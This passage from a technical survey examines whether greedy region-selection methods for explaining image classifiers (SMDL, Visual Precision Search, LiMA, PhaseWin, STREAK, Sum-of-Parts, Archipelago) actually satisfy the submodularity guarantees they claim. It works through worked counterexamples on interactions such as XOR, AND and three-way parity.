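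The ratio changes only line 2 of the proof. The separate gains add up to at least γ times the gap, so each pick closes at least γ/k of the gap, and greedy search reaches at least 1 − e^(−γ) of the best score. Das and Kempe proved this for choosing variables in a linear regression, where the objective is R², the share of variance that the chosen variables explain. R² never falls when a variable is added, so line 1 holds automatically. A classifier's score on a partly masked image can fall when a region is added, so line 1 is not guaranteed there.

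Bian, Buhmann and colleagues (2017), in *Guarantees for Greedy Maximization of Non-submodular Functions with Applications*, add a second quantity, the curvature α. It is the smallest number for which every region keeps at least a share 1 − α of its gain, whatever other regions come into view. A curvature of 0 means that gains never shrink, and a curvature of 1 means that a region's gain can vanish completely. For a monotone response, greedy search then reaches at least

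(1/α) × (1 − e^(−αγ))

of the best score. When α is 0, the formula is replaced by its limit, γ.

| Submodularity ratio γ | α = 0 | α = 0.5 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.22 |

Low curvature raises the bound a great deal when γ is near 1 and hardly at all when γ is small. Bian and colleagues also show that the bound is tight. For every pair of curvature and γ values, there is a response on which greedy search does no better than the exact finite-k version of the bound. Selecting more regions can make up for a low γ. For example, with a curvature of 1 and γ = 0.5, a greedy set of 2k regions again reaches at least 63% of the best score for k regions.

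Neither quantity removes the need for monotonicity. In the example with u, γ = 1 because the separate gains always add up to at least the joint gain, but greedy search can still end up arbitrarily far below the best score. A high submodularity ratio is therefore reassuring about greedy search only if the score also never falls when a region is added.

### Searching when the score can fall

For responses that are submodular but not monotone, Buchbinder, Feldman and colleagues add randomness to greedy search in *Submodular Maximization with Cardinality Constraints*. At each step, their random greedy algorithm lists up to k regions with the largest gains, leaving out any that would lower the score. It then adds one of them at random, each with probability 1/k, so it may add nothing if the list has fewer than k regions. The expected score is at least 1/e, about 37%, of the best score for at most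 k regions. If the response is also monotone, the guarantee rises to about 63%.

Random selection repairs line 1 of the proof. No region has more than a 1/k chance of being added at any step, so a harmful region such as u often stays out. Suppose there are 30 regions, including u, and the budget is k = 10. Once two other regions have been added, u no longer raises the score and is no longer a candidate. It can therefore be added only in the first two steps, with a chance of at most 10% at each, so the expected score is at least about 8.5, compared with 2 for ordinary greedy search.

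This guarantee is much less useful for a full insertion curve. The list depends on the budget k, so different budgets lead to different orders. For a budget of ten, the proof by Buchbinder and Feldman guarantees 10% of the best ten-region score after the first pick, 33% after the fifth and 39% after the tenth. Buchbinder and Feldman also cite a proof that no algorithm evaluating a polynomial number of sets can guarantee more than 49.1% in general.

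Someone who wants the highest point of the response, at any size, can use double greedy search. It keeps two sets, one that starts empty and one that starts with every region, and considers each region once:

1. It computes a, the gain from adding the region to the first set, and b, the gain from removing it from the second. Negative values count as zero.
2. It adds the region to the first set with probability a/(a + b), and otherwise removes it from the second. If a and b are both zero, it adds the region.

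The two sets are identical at the end. If the response is submodular and never negative, their expected score is at least half the best score any set can reach. On the dog photograph, the algorithm always keeps the head and the paw and drops the fence, which gives the peak score of 0.80. However, it does not let the user choose the number of regions, and it does not rank them.

### Weak submodularity and neural networks

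*Streaming Weak Submodularity* (Elenberg, Dimakis and colleagues, 2017) applies this theory to image attribution. The paper calls a monotone function weakly submodular when its submodularity ratio is bounded below by some γ. Its algorithm, STREAK, processes each region once, in random order, and keeps it if its gain passes a threshold. STREAK runs many thresholds in parallel and returns the best resulting set.

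"Streaming Weak Submodularity: Interpreting Neural Networks on the Fly" retrained the Inception V3 network to recognise five types of flower, divided each photograph into at most 30 superpixels and used STREAK to choose five that gave the target flower a high probability. STREAK ran about ten times faster than LIME, and its explanations looked about as good. The quality comparison rests on example images, in which STREAK picked out the flower and some versions of LIME did not.

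The theory does little to explain that success. Elenberg and colleagues state that the classifier's response is "neither monotone nor submodular in general", so their guarantee does not cover it. Even where the guarantee applies, it is very weak. Its formula is

(1 − ε) × (γ/2) × (3 − e^(−γ/2) − 2√(2 − e^(−γ/2)))

where ε sets the spacing of the thresholds. For a fully submodular response, with γ = 1 and ε close to zero, this comes to about 1.6% of the best score. Elenberg and colleagues call the bound loose and attribute the shortfall at γ = 1 to their analysis rather than to the algorithm.

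Nobody appears to have measured γ or α on a real attribution response. Elenberg and colleagues describe γ as hard to compute and give no value for the flower classifier. Das and Kempe measured γ on regression data, where it was well above the older bounds based on eigenvalues. Bian and colleagues calculated both quantities only along the path that greedy search took, because the full versions require an exhaustive search. On that path, γ was close to 1 for an experimental design problem but about 0.15 for some randomly generated linear programs. They used CIFAR-10 photographs only to build a matrix of similarities between images, without a classifier.

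Measuring γ is feasible when there are few regions. The scores from Wang and Wang's exhaustive check of 16 patches could be used to calculate γ exactly, by comparing about 43 million pairs of sets, without running the model again. The same scores could be used to count how many of the 524,288 marginal gains are negative, which cannot be determined from γ alone.

With more regions, random masks can partially test for submodularity. If a response is submodular and regions appear in random order, the average gain never increases from one step to the next. The average curve must therefore lie on or above the straight line between its endpoints, which Hama and colleagues use as their reference. For example, if the masked image scores 0.10 and the full image 0.90, versions with a random half of the regions visible must average at least 0.50. An average that is lower by more than sampling error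 rules out submodularity, but a higher one doesn't establish it.

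## Are the objectives that greedy attribution maximises submodular?

Greedy attribution methods often maximise something other than the response G. SMDL, Visual Precision Search and LiMA, which have overlapping authors, each search for regions that raise a sum of several scores. Their designers called these sums submodular and cited the 63% guarantee. In June 2026, Gu and colleagues proved that the central part of all three sums, a two-sided score, can be submodular only if it is additive.

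### Four scores added together

SMDL (Chen et al., 2024) uses another method's saliency map to group small patches of an image into regions, then runs greedy search on the sum of four scores. Three of the scores use cosine similarity to compare features, the lists of numbers that represent images inside a network. Cosine similarity is 1 for features pointing in the same direction and 0 for features at right angles.

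| Score | Value for a set of regions S |
|---|---|
| Confidence | how certain a specially trained network is when only S is visible |
| Effectiveness | each region's distance to the most similar other region in S, added up |
| Consistency | similarity to the target features when only S is visible |
| Collaboration | 1 minus the similarity to the target features when S is hidden |

Chen and colleagues state in one lemma that the sum has diminishing returns and in another that it never falls as regions are added. Both lemmas assume that the added region "is contributing to model interpretation". In the proofs, this means that the gradient is positive, so a small step towards revealing the region raises the score. The conclusion of the second lemma is that revealing the region raises the score. For the confidence, consistency and collaboration scores, this is little more than a restatement of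 the assumption.

The premise also excludes regions that lower the score, such as the fence in the dog photograph. The lemma therefore does not cover them, but monotonicity must hold for every region in every context. Applying the guarantee after discarding these regions would still require proof that each remaining region does not lower the score in any context, and that returns diminish.

The proof of diminishing returns relies on regions being small. It treats the gains in confidence, consistency and collaboration as close to zero, whether few or many regions are already visible, and concludes that the differences between these gains are also about zero. But submodularity depends on the sign of those differences. If a region's gain grows from 0.01 to 0.03 as others are revealed, both gains are close to zero, yet returns are increasing. The regions are also not very small. In the tests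 on bird photographs, each of the 25 regions covered 4% of the image, so the consistency score's entire increase was spread over only 25 steps.

For the remaining score, effectiveness, the proof gives a definite inequality, but it fails in a small example. Suppose two visible regions have features at right angles. Each is at distance 1 from the other, so the score is 2. Revealing a third region whose features lie halfway between them, at 45 degrees to both, puts every region's nearest neighbour at distance 0.29 and lowers the score to 0.88. Revealing a fourth region with the same features as the third lowers it only to 0.59. Adding this fourth region directly to the original two would have lowered the score by 1.12, but adding it to the three lowers it by 0.29, so its gain is greater in the larger set. The effectiveness score is therefore neither monotone nor submodular. The proof assumes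 that a new region shortens more distances in a larger set, but regions already in the set may have shortened them.

The effectiveness score is not a minor term, either. On the Celeb-A face photographs, removing it cut SMDL's insertion area from 0.575 to 0.262.

### The same argument for object detectors

An object detector returns boxes, each with a class and a confidence. To explain one detection, Chen, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Object-level Foundation Models via Visual Precision Search*, multiply each candidate box's overlap with the target box by its confidence in the target class, and take the highest product as the response G. Their objective has two parts:

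objective(S) = G(S) + 1 − G(U without S)

The regions in S should be enough to recover the detection, and hiding them should make it disappear. SMDL's consistency and collaboration scores add up to the same expression, where G is the similarity to the target features.

In the supplement, Chen and colleagues argue that this objective is monotone and submodular. They expand the detector's output to first order and assume that the added region is "valid", which again means that the gradients are positive. Monotonicity then follows directly. To show diminishing returns, the two halves of the proof need the gradients to change in opposite directions as regions appear, which is impossible for the same detector. The half for G(S) requires the gain in box position from a new region to shrink as more of the image becomes visible, while the other half requires the gradient for box position to grow.

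Chen and colleagues limit their claim to detectors that return candidate boxes with confidence scores for any combination of regions, including low-confidence boxes. They concede that detectors built on multimodal language models, which may give no confidence scores, "do not fully satisfy these assumptions". They also acknowledge that revealing more regions sometimes lowers the object score because some regions count against the detection, which means the response is not monotone.

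The method's gains are not limited to the models that the theory covers. On RefCOCO, where the model must find the object that a phrase describes, the method improved faithfulness over the best earlier method by 20.1% for Grounding DINO, a conventional detector in this respect. It improved faithfulness by 66.9% for Florence-2, which is built like a multimodal language model. The search's success therefore does not seem to depend on the conditions of the proof.

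### Why the two-sided score cannot have diminishing returns

Replacing the 1 in the objective with G(U) changes every value by the same constant and gives the two-sided score:

F(S) = G(S) + G(U) − G(U without S)

Gu and colleagues start by adding F for a set to F for its complement, the regions outside the set. All terms except G(U) cancel:

F(S) + F(U without S) = 2G(U)

Their theorem follows from this identity and holds for any response G. They write the proof with unions and intersections of sets, but the version below uses marginal gains.

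1. The two values of F always have the same sum, so whatever i adds to F by joining S, F for the complement loses when i leaves it. The gain of i given S therefore equals the gain of i given all the other regions outside S.
2. Take a set T that contains S, and a region i outside T. Fewer regions lie outside T than outside S.
3. If F is submodular, i gains at least as much when joining the other regions outside T as when joining the larger set of other regions outside S.
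4. By step 1, these two gains equal the gain of i given T and the gain of i given S. So i gains at least as much given T as given S.
5. Step 4 is the definition of supermodularity. F is both submodular and supermodular, so it is modular.

The supplement to Visual Precision Search derives a strict inequality in which a region's gain always shrinks as the set grows. This inequality fails for every detector and every region because, as a special case of step 1, a region adds exactly as much to F when it comes first as when it comes last.

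The interactions show where the returns go. G(S) contributes the usual interaction between i and j in the context S. In the term G(U without S), revealing a region in S means hiding it, so the same four kinds of value appear around the complementary context R, which contains every region outside S except i and j. Subtracting gives

interaction in F given S = interaction in G given S − interaction in G given R

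Exchanging S and R reverses the sign. Every redundancy in F therefore has an equally strong synergy in the complementary context, and the average interaction over all contexts is zero. For example, suppose a response is 1 when three regions are all visible and 0 otherwise. F is 0 with no regions visible, 1 with one or two, and 2 with all three. The gains are 1, 0 and 1, so returns diminish and then increase.

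The theorem is enough to answer the question for Visual Precision Search, because that method's objective differs from F only by a constant. SMDL's objective also includes the confidence and effectiveness scores. These could in principle add enough diminishing returns to outweigh every synergy in F, but the published proof does not show that they do, and the effectiveness score has increasing returns of its own.

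### When the two-sided score is additive

Gu and colleagues call the condition for F to be modular "extremely restrictive" because each interaction in G must exactly match the one in the complementary context. They add that if F were modular, regions would not genuinely interact, whereas vision models show both redundancy and synergy.

The interaction identity does not support that last step. If G has individual effects Δᵢ and pairwise effects Δᵢⱼ but no effects of larger groups, the interaction between i and j is Δᵢⱼ in every context, so the subtraction always gives zero. F is therefore modular however strong the pairwise effects are, whether they are redundant, synergistic or a mixture.

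The gains in F then have a familiar meaning. On an empty image, region i adds Δᵢ to G. As the last region, it adds Δᵢ plus all its pairwise effects. F's gain is the sum of the two:

gain of i in F = 2Δᵢ + the sum of Δᵢⱼ over the other regions j

The Shapley value splits each pairwise effect equally between its two members, so this gain is twice the Shapley value. Greedy search on F therefore ranks regions by Shapley value.

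The bicycle from the discussion of greedy search is such a case, because its frame and wheels overlap in pairs but have no three-way effect.

| Region | Gain in G when added first | Gain in G when added last | Gain in F in every context | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frame | 0.42 | 0.00 | 0.42 | 0.21 |
| Each wheel | 0.40 | 0.19 | 0.59 | 0.295 |

Greedy search on G starts with the frame and so misses the best pair, the two wheels, which greedy search on F finds. The necessity term shows that the frame is dispensable, since hiding it from the full photograph changes nothing.

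In the three-region construction by Hama and colleagues, the Shapley ranking misses the largest insertion area. This construction also has only pairwise effects, so greedy search on the two-sided score F misses that area too, while greedy search on G finds it.

Exact modularity is a very restrictive condition for more than a few regions. The values of F on half of the 2ⁿ sets determine the rest, and an additive score needs only one gain per region, so G must satisfy 2ⁿ⁻¹ − n independent equations. For three regions there is one equation, which requires the three-way effect to be zero. For ten regions there are 502, and a trained network is very unlikely to satisfy them all exactly.

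The theorem does not establish whether F is nearly additive. F can be exactly additive even when pairs of regions show redundancy and synergy, so observing both in a model is not evidence against near-additivity. Interactions whose strength depends on which other regions are visible would be evidence against it. If those interactions are weak, F is close to additive, and greedy search comes close to maximising it whether or not F is submodular.

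### How LiMA dropped the guarantee

In the April 2025 version of LiMA, the successor to SMDL, Chen and colleagues again designed a "submodular function" from the four scores, with lemmas that assumed a contributing region. They also introduced a faster search that builds the ranking from both ends, choosing the most important remaining region and one of the least important at each step. They stated a guarantee of 1 − 1/e − ε for this search, where ε depends on how many candidates the search considers for the bottom of the ranking.

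The October 2026 text assumes neither submodularity nor monotonicity and gives no such bound. It tests the objective by removing one component at a time, and these tests "are not interpreted as evidence of submodularity".

Other papers shifted in the same direction between the two versions. Gu and colleagues replaced the "submodular-style narrative" of their 2025 conference paper on PhaseWin. In *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) use LiMA's search to train classifiers to rely on the same evidence when an image is flipped or rotated. They call the search "submodular-optimization-inspired" and do not rely on a formal guarantee, because their score comes from a network's nonlinear responses.

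The theorem by Gu and colleagues does not quite cover LiMA's objective, though. The April 2025 version weights consistency by 20 and collaboration by 5, and with unequal weights the sum over a set and its complement is no longer constant. For the weighted sum of these two terms to be submodular, every interaction in G would have to be zero or negative, and interactions in complementary contexts could differ in size by at most a factor of four. A non-additive submodular objective is therefore possible, but only if G is submodular. Gu and colleagues reject that assumption for vision models, in which some regions become informative only in combination.

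### Why greedy search still scores well

Gu and colleagues measured the following scores on 5,000 ImageNet photographs that the CLIP ViT-L/14 model classified correctly. They divided each photograph into 50 superpixels. HSIC estimates how strongly the model's output depends on random masks, and Grad-ECLIP is a gradient method designed for CLIP.

| Method | Insertion area | Deletion area | Model evaluations per image |
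|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy search | 0.824 | 0.139 | 1,736 |
| PhaseWin | 0.799 | 0.163 | 872 |
| HSIC | 0.676 | 0.262 | 1,536 |
| Grad-ECLIP | 0.649 | 0.279 | not reported |
| RISE | 0.636 | 0.316 | 5,000 |

The pattern was the same on a ResNet-101 classifier, where greedy search had an insertion area of 0.793, compared with 0.613 for HSIC, the best method that did not use search.

Gu and colleagues explain the success by the form of the test. Insertion area rewards an early rise, and greedy search takes the largest immediate gain. The definition of F makes the link more exact. Averaging F over the n steps of a ranking gives

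mean of F = insertion area − deletion area + G(U)

The last term is the same for every ranking, so if the search and the test use the same mask and count every step equally, the ranking with the highest average F also has the largest difference between the two areas. Greedy search may not find that ranking, but it directly optimises the quantity the benchmark measures, unlike HSIC, RISE and the gradient methods. This holds whether or not returns diminish.

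It also means that the lead partly reflects what the methods optimise, as with TRACE. Gu and colleagues also report μ-fidelity, which greedy search does not optimise. It correlates the importance assigned to a group of pixels with the drop in the score when those pixels are masked. On CLIP ViT-L/14, greedy search scored 0.174 and a plain gradient map scored 0.188, even though the gradient map's insertion area was only 0.440. Chen and colleagues point out that even an accurate explanation may score poorly on μ-fidelity, because the output need not be a linear combination of the inputs. Still, the ranking of the methods depends heavily on the measure used.

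The size of the lead depends on how much computation the other methods get. In LiMA's own comparison on a CLIP ViT-L model, RISE used 500 masks instead of 5,000 and had an insertion area of 0.535, while LiMA reached 0.744 with 1,660 evaluations. The set-ups differ in other ways too, so the number of masks may not explain all of the change in RISE's score.

The ablations suggest that both halves of the two-sided score matter. On the bird photographs, Chen and colleagues obtained an insertion area of 0.691 with the consistency score alone and 0.541 with the collaboration score alone. Collaboration did better on deletion, with 0.077 against 0.102. Combining the two gave 0.718 for insertion and 0.064 for deletion, better than either alone on both measures. Adding the confidence and effectiveness scores improved these only slightly, to 0.726 and 0.061.

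Checking every candidate at each step also increases the insertion area. For the ImageBind model, ordinary greedy search reached an insertion area of 0.810 in 32 seconds per image, while LiMA's default search from both ends reached 0.746 in 20 seconds.

### What PhaseWin's guarantee assumes instead

In each phase, PhaseWin measures the gain of every remaining region and accepts the region with the largest gain. Regions with gains close to the largest form a shortlist, regions with tiny gains drop out, and the rest wait for the next phase. Within the phase, PhaseWin re-evaluates only a small window of the shortlist, which halves the number of evaluations in the table.

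Gu and colleagues prove a guarantee for this procedure without assuming that F is submodular over regions. They assume that F is monotone and that the regions fall into blocks, such as the parts of one object. The first visible region of a block brings a substantial gain, and the gains from new blocks diminish. Every further region of the same block adds at most a small amount ε. PhaseWin's first k regions then satisfy

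F(Pₖ) ≥ C × (best F for k regions − kε)

where C approaches 1 − 1/e as the thresholds approach those of exact greedy search. The number of phases is at most one more than the number of blocks, so with a fixed number of blocks and a fixed window size, the cost grows linearly with the number of regions.

This block structure conflicts with the identity that Gu and colleagues prove in the same paper, by which a region adds the same amount to F whether it is inserted first or last. Suppose two regions belong to the same block, a new block adds at least 0.40, and ε is 0.02. Either region adds at least 0.40 to F when it is inserted into an empty image, because it is the first from its block. The same region adds at most 0.02 when it is inserted last, because the other region from its block is already present. This contradiction arises whenever ε is smaller than the smallest gain from a new block,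 and the proof of linear complexity requires ε to be that small.

The assumptions can therefore hold for the two-sided score only if every block contains a single region. There are then as many blocks as regions, and the bound on the number of model evaluations grows with the square of the number of regions, as it does for ordinary greedy search. Because each region's first and last gains are equal, its gain also varies by less than 2ε across contexts, so F is nearly additive. PhaseWin did use fewer evaluations when measured, but this theorem doesn't explain why.

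A further assumption links F to the response that the benchmark measures. It requires constants such that, for every set S,

λ₁G(S) + b₁ ≤ F(S) ≤ λ₂G(S) + b₂

Some constants always exist because both scores are bounded, but the guarantee is trivial if they are too loose. Suppose the response ranges from 0.10 to 0.95 and the full image scores 0.90. With λ₁ and λ₂ both set to 1, the range alone gives b₁ = −0.05 and b₂ = 0.80. Even with ε = 0 and C = 0.63, the guaranteed response is about −0.23, which any ranking achieves.

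Gu and colleagues show with a counterexample that some link of this kind is necessary. In it, the regions form a row, and G counts the neighbouring pairs in which exactly one region is visible. G is submodular but not monotone. It has the same value for any set and its complement, and G(U) is zero, so F is zero for every set. All orders are therefore equally good for a search on F, even though they produce different values of G. With six regions, revealing them from left to right never raises G above 1, while revealing every other region raises it to 5.

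The response in this counterexample has only pairwise effects, and all its Shapley values are zero. F is additive, monotone and submodular, so every greedy ranking maximises it, including the one on which G peaks at 1. Greedy search on G would reach at least 4.

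## What goes wrong when regions matter only in combination?

Greedy search compares regions by their immediate gains, so it can overlook a region that helps only once another region is visible. A list of importance scores has a related weakness, because it gives each region one number even if the region's effect depends on which others are visible.

### OR, AND and two forms of XOR

With two regions, a and b, the response consists of four values, one for each subset of the regions. If either region alone is enough for the full score, the response is an OR and the regions are redundant. If both are required, it is an AND and the regions are synergistic.

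An XOR ("exclusive or") model takes two bits and outputs "different" if exactly one of them is 1, and "same" otherwise. When a mask hides one bit of the input 1, 1, the output depends on the value that replaces it.

| Response | Neither | a | b | Both | Interaction | Monotone | Submodular |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | yes | yes |
| AND | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 | yes | no |
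| XOR, hidden bits averaged out, score for "same" | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | +0.5 | yes | no |
| XOR, hidden bits set to 0, score for "different" | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −2 | no | yes |

Averaging out a hidden bit means replacing it with coin flips and taking the mean output. One visible bit carries no information about whether the two match, so the score stays at 0.5 until both are visible. XOR averaged this way behaves like an AND. If hidden bits are set to 0 instead and both true bits are 1, revealing either bit creates a mismatch and raises the score for "different" to 1. Revealing the other bit removes the mismatch and returns the score to 0.

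The choice of target also matters. With hidden bits set to 0, the score for "same" starts at 1, falls to 0 when one bit appears and returns to 1 when the second does. With averaging, the score for "different" stays at 0.5 and then drops to 0. XOR is therefore monotone only when the mask averages over hidden values and the target is the model's own answer.

Zero causes trouble here because it is also a real bit value, so the model treats it as evidence. *Hide&Seek* (Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps, 2026) avoids fixed values for a related reason. It trains one network to select features and another to predict from the selection. If hidden features always become zero, the two networks can learn to encode the answer in which features are hidden. *Hide&Seek* replaces them with random draws from each feature's own distribution, which makes this much harder.

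Even for a simple AND of two features, the attributions can depend on the baseline. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) uses the product x₁x₂ at the input (1, 1). From a baseline of (0, 0), the Shapley values are ½ and ½. Integrated gradients, which adds up the model's gradients along a straight path from the baseline to the input, gives the same split. From a baseline of (1, 0), integrated gradients assigns 0 to the first feature and 1 to the second, because only the second changes.

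Now suppose the two features are always equal in the data and the mask fills in a hidden value from the visible one. Either feature alone then yields the full product of 1, so the AND has become an OR, even though the model and the input are unchanged.

### A decoy that greedy search prefers

In this invented example, an empty image scores 0.50. Regions a and b together add 0.40, but neither adds anything alone. A decoy region, d, always adds 0.05. The score never falls when a region is added, so it meets one of the two conditions for the greedy guarantee.

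Greedy search picks d first because no other region has a positive gain. At the next step a and b both have a gain of zero, so it picks one of them arbitrarily.

| Order | One region | Two regions | Three regions | Insertion area | Deletion area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| d, a, b (greedy) | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.95 | 0.683 | 0.633 |
| a, b, d | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.783 | 0.533 |

With two regions, greedy search reaches 0.55, while the best pair reaches 0.90. Greedy search therefore gains 0.05 of an available 0.40, or 12.5%. If the response were monotone and submodular, it would be guaranteed at least 75%. The submodularity ratio is 0 because the separate gains of a and b sum to zero. The best subsets are also not nested, since d is the best single region but is not in the best pair.

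Shapley values order these regions correctly. Adding region a raises the response by 0.40 if b is already present and by nothing otherwise, so its average gain over all orders is 0.20. The same holds for b, while d has a value of 0.05. The two-sided score also orders them correctly. This response has no interactions among three or more regions, so the scores of 0.40, 0.40 and 0.10 are twice the Shapley values. The score's necessity term captures a and b because hiding either one from the full image lowers the response by 0.40.

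The two-sided score loses this advantage once the group has three members. Suppose a, b and c add the 0.40 only when all three are present. Greedy search on the two-sided score still picks a first, but the second member of a three-way AND adds nothing to that score. The decoy, d, adds 0.10, so it comes second. The order a, d, b, c has an insertion area of 0.64, slightly worse than the 0.65 of plain greedy search and well below the 0.71 of the order a, b, c, d.

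Shapley values still rank the three members first, at 0.13 each. In a group of m regions, each member receives 0.40/m, which falls below the decoy's 0.05 once the group has more than eight members. The order with the largest insertion area changes at the same size, because putting the decoy first adds 0.05 at each of m steps, while finishing the group one step earlier adds 0.40 at one step. The Shapley order therefore has the largest insertion area for every group size in this example.

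Ranking regions by Shapley value does not always identify the best set. When the group has nine members, the best nine regions are the group, which scores 0.90. The top nine by Shapley value are the decoy and eight of the group's members, which together score 0.55.

Searching over pairs would solve the original example, since a and b have the largest joint gain of any pair. But 50 regions form 1,225 pairs and 19,600 triples, so this remedy is practical only for small groups.

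### When an interaction changes sign

In the decoy example a single score per region gives a useful ranking. Three-way parity is a response for which no such scores work. It equals 1 if an odd number of three regions is visible and 0 otherwise:

G = 0 for no regions, 1 for one, 0 for two, 1 for three

While c is hidden, a and b form the XOR from the table, and their interaction is 0 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −2. Revealing c changes the interaction to 1 − 0 − 0 + 1 = +2. Because the sign changes, the response is neither submodular nor supermodular, and it is also not monotone.

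Region a adds 1 to the output if both or neither of the other two regions are visible, and subtracts 1 if exactly one is. Any fixed score for a is therefore wrong by at least 1 in some context. The best least-squares additive fit to the eight values is the constant 0.5, which explains none of the variation. Adding a term for every pair does not improve the fit.

The Shapley value of each region is nevertheless 1/3, because the three values must add up to the total change of 1. An insertion test would not expose the problem, because every order produces the values 1, 0 and 1, which gives every ranking the same area of 0.67.

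Interaction indices score pairs and larger groups of regions as well as single regions. Patel, Strobel and Zick (2020), in *High Dimensional Model Explanations*, motivate them with a film review containing the phrase "not a bad movie". The classifier classified the review as positive, and deleting either "not" or "bad" would have changed the classification to negative, but LIME gave both words strongly negative scores.

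Patel and colleagues recommend the Banzhaf interaction index, which for a pair of regions is the unweighted average of their interaction over all contexts. They prove that it is the only index that satisfies four axioms, and show that it also arises from approximating the model with a polynomial. *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (2026) lists several Shapley-based alternatives, which weight the contexts differently.

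For an OR or an AND of two regions there is only one context, so the Banzhaf index equals the interaction itself. For parity, the indices disagree:

| Index for three-way parity | Each region | Each pair | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banzhaf interaction | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Shapley–Taylor, up to pairs | 1 | −0.67 | none |

The Banzhaf index averages the pair interactions of −2 and +2 to zero, so anyone who looked only at its scores for single regions and pairs would conclude that nothing in the image mattered. The Shapley–Taylor index must distribute the whole change in score, so it assigns the three-way effect to pairs. Its scores add up to the correct total (3 − 2 = 1), but its pair score of −0.67 doesn't match the interaction in either context.

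### How large is the error of single-region scores?

You, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Sum-of-Parts*, measure how badly any list of single-region scores must fit a response. For each set S they calculate two errors, where w(S) is the sum of the scores of the regions in S:

insertion error = |G(S) − G(none) − w(S)|

deletion error = |G(U) − G(U without S) − w(S)|

They then add up each error over all possible sets.

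If a model outputs 1 only when all d regions are present (an AND), additive scores can easily describe its output under insertion. With every score set to zero, the prediction is right for every set except the full one, so the total error is 1. Deletion is much harder to describe because hiding any region lowers the output from 1 to 0. Each region would need a score of 1 to match that drop, but the scores of any two regions would then sum to 2, while hiding both lowers the output by only 1.

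You et al. make insertion hard as well by using two overlapping ANDs. They divide the regions into three equal blocks. The response increases by 1 when the first and second blocks are completely visible, and by another 1 when the second and third are.

Their theorems state that certain quantities from linear programming are lower bounds on the total error, whatever the scores. The theorems do not say how fast the bounds grow. You and colleagues conjecture exponential growth in both cases, after fitting curves to computed values for 2 to 20 features:

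- deletion error for one AND: about −1.030 + e^(−1.171 + 0.665d)
- insertion error for two overlapping ANDs: about 4.778 + e^(1.332 + 0.198d)

The first fit is close, with a relative error of 0.012, while the second is rougher, at 0.188. At 18 regions, the second fit gives about 138, although setting every score to zero achieves 128.

Exponential growth itself can be proved in a few lines for both responses. For one AND, the regions are interchangeable and the total error is a convex function of the scores, so equal scores can achieve the smallest total error. When the number of regions, d, is even, the best common score is 2/d, and the smallest total error is the number of ways to choose half of the regions, minus 1. With 20 regions that is 184,755, and the fitted curve gives about 185,000.

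For the overlapping ANDs, the argument uses interactions:

1. Take one region i from the first block and one region j from the second, with the rest of both blocks visible.
2. The interaction between i and j is 1, whichever part of the third block is visible.
3. Additive scores have no interactions, so their errors on the four sets that define this interaction add up to at least 1.
4. The third block has 2^(d/3) possible visible parts, and each gives four different sets. The total error is therefore at least 2^(d/3).

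Zero scores have a total error of exactly twice that bound, so the true minimum lies between the two.

You et al. conclude that models built from single features are "fundamentally incapable of modeling high-dimensional data". The total errors support this only weakly, because the number of sets grows even faster than the total error. For one AND, the average deletion error per set falls from 0.31 with four regions to 0.18 with twenty. For the overlapping ANDs with 18 regions, the average insertion error is at most 0.0005.

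A small average error can hide a large error on the full image, which is the input being explained. Zero scores fit the overlapping ANDs on almost every set only because the response is zero on those sets. On the full image, they are wrong by 2.

### Giving the score to groups

The errors disappear if scores can be assigned to groups of features. You et al. prove that a polynomial whose terms involve m different groups of features needs at most m group scores for zero insertion and deletion error. A group's score counts toward an insertion only when all its features are visible, and toward a deletion as soon as one of them is hidden. The overlapping ANDs need two groups with a score of 1 each, and the decoy example needs the group {a, b} with a score of 0.40 and the group {d} with a score of 0.05.

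Some responses need many more groups. Describing three-way parity exactly takes seven, with a score of 1 for each region, −2 for each pair and 4 for all three. A response to n regions can need 2ⁿ − 1 groups, which is as many as the response has scores, excluding the score of the empty image.

The Sum-of-Parts method learns to group image patches. One attention module proposes up to 20 groups, each containing 20% of the patches. A frozen classifier makes a prediction from each group alone, and a second attention module selects a few groups and weights their predictions. The final output is the sum of these weighted predictions, so the group contributions add up to it exactly.

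You et al. compared Sum-of-Parts on ImageNet-S with classifiers that see only the 20% of patches that an attribution method ranks highest. Sum-of-Parts had an insertion area of 0.930 and a deletion area of 0.109. The corresponding areas were 0.878 and 0.421 with SHAP, and 0.859 and 0.476 with LIME.

These numbers describe the new predictors, not the original classifier. The original misclassified 9.7% of the images, while Sum-of-Parts misclassified 26.7%. The theorem doesn't cover the learned groups, because they need not match the combinations the original classifier responds to.

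### Finding the groups in an existing model

Archipelago, which Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu (2020), in *How does this interaction affect me?*, introduced, leaves the model unchanged and looks for its interactions. Checking a pair of regions in every context would take exponentially many evaluations, so its detector, ArchDetect, checks only two:

1. It measures the interaction of each pair with all other regions visible, and again with all others hidden.
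2. It squares the two values and averages them.
3. It takes the pairs with the largest averages and merges any that overlap. If a interacts with b and b with c, all three form one group.
4. It gives each group I the score G(I) − G(none), the effect of revealing that group alone.

For 50 regions this takes about 2,550 evaluations. In the decoy example, ArchDetect finds the pair a and b and assigns 0.40 to it and 0.05 to d. It also detects three-way parity, because it squares −2 and +2 before they can cancel, as they do in the pairwise Banzhaf index, which misses the parity.

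Tsang and colleagues tested several detectors on functions of 40 features with known interactions. They scored each detector by the area under the ROC curve for ranking pairs, where 1 means every interacting pair ranks above every non-interacting pair and 0.5 is chance.

| Detector | Products of pairs | Two overlapping 20-way ANDs |
|---|---|---|
| ArchDetect | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Two-way ANOVA | 1.0 | 0.51 |
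| Neural Interaction Detection | 0.94 | 0.52 |
| Shapley interaction index | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| Shapley–Taylor index | 1.0 | 0.50 |

Two features in a 20-way AND interact only when the other 18 are visible. If each feature is visible with probability one half, all 18 are visible in one context out of 262,144. ArchDetect evaluates this context directly. But Tsang and colleagues chose test functions with interactions in the contexts that ArchDetect checks, so its perfect score mainly confirms that it works as designed.

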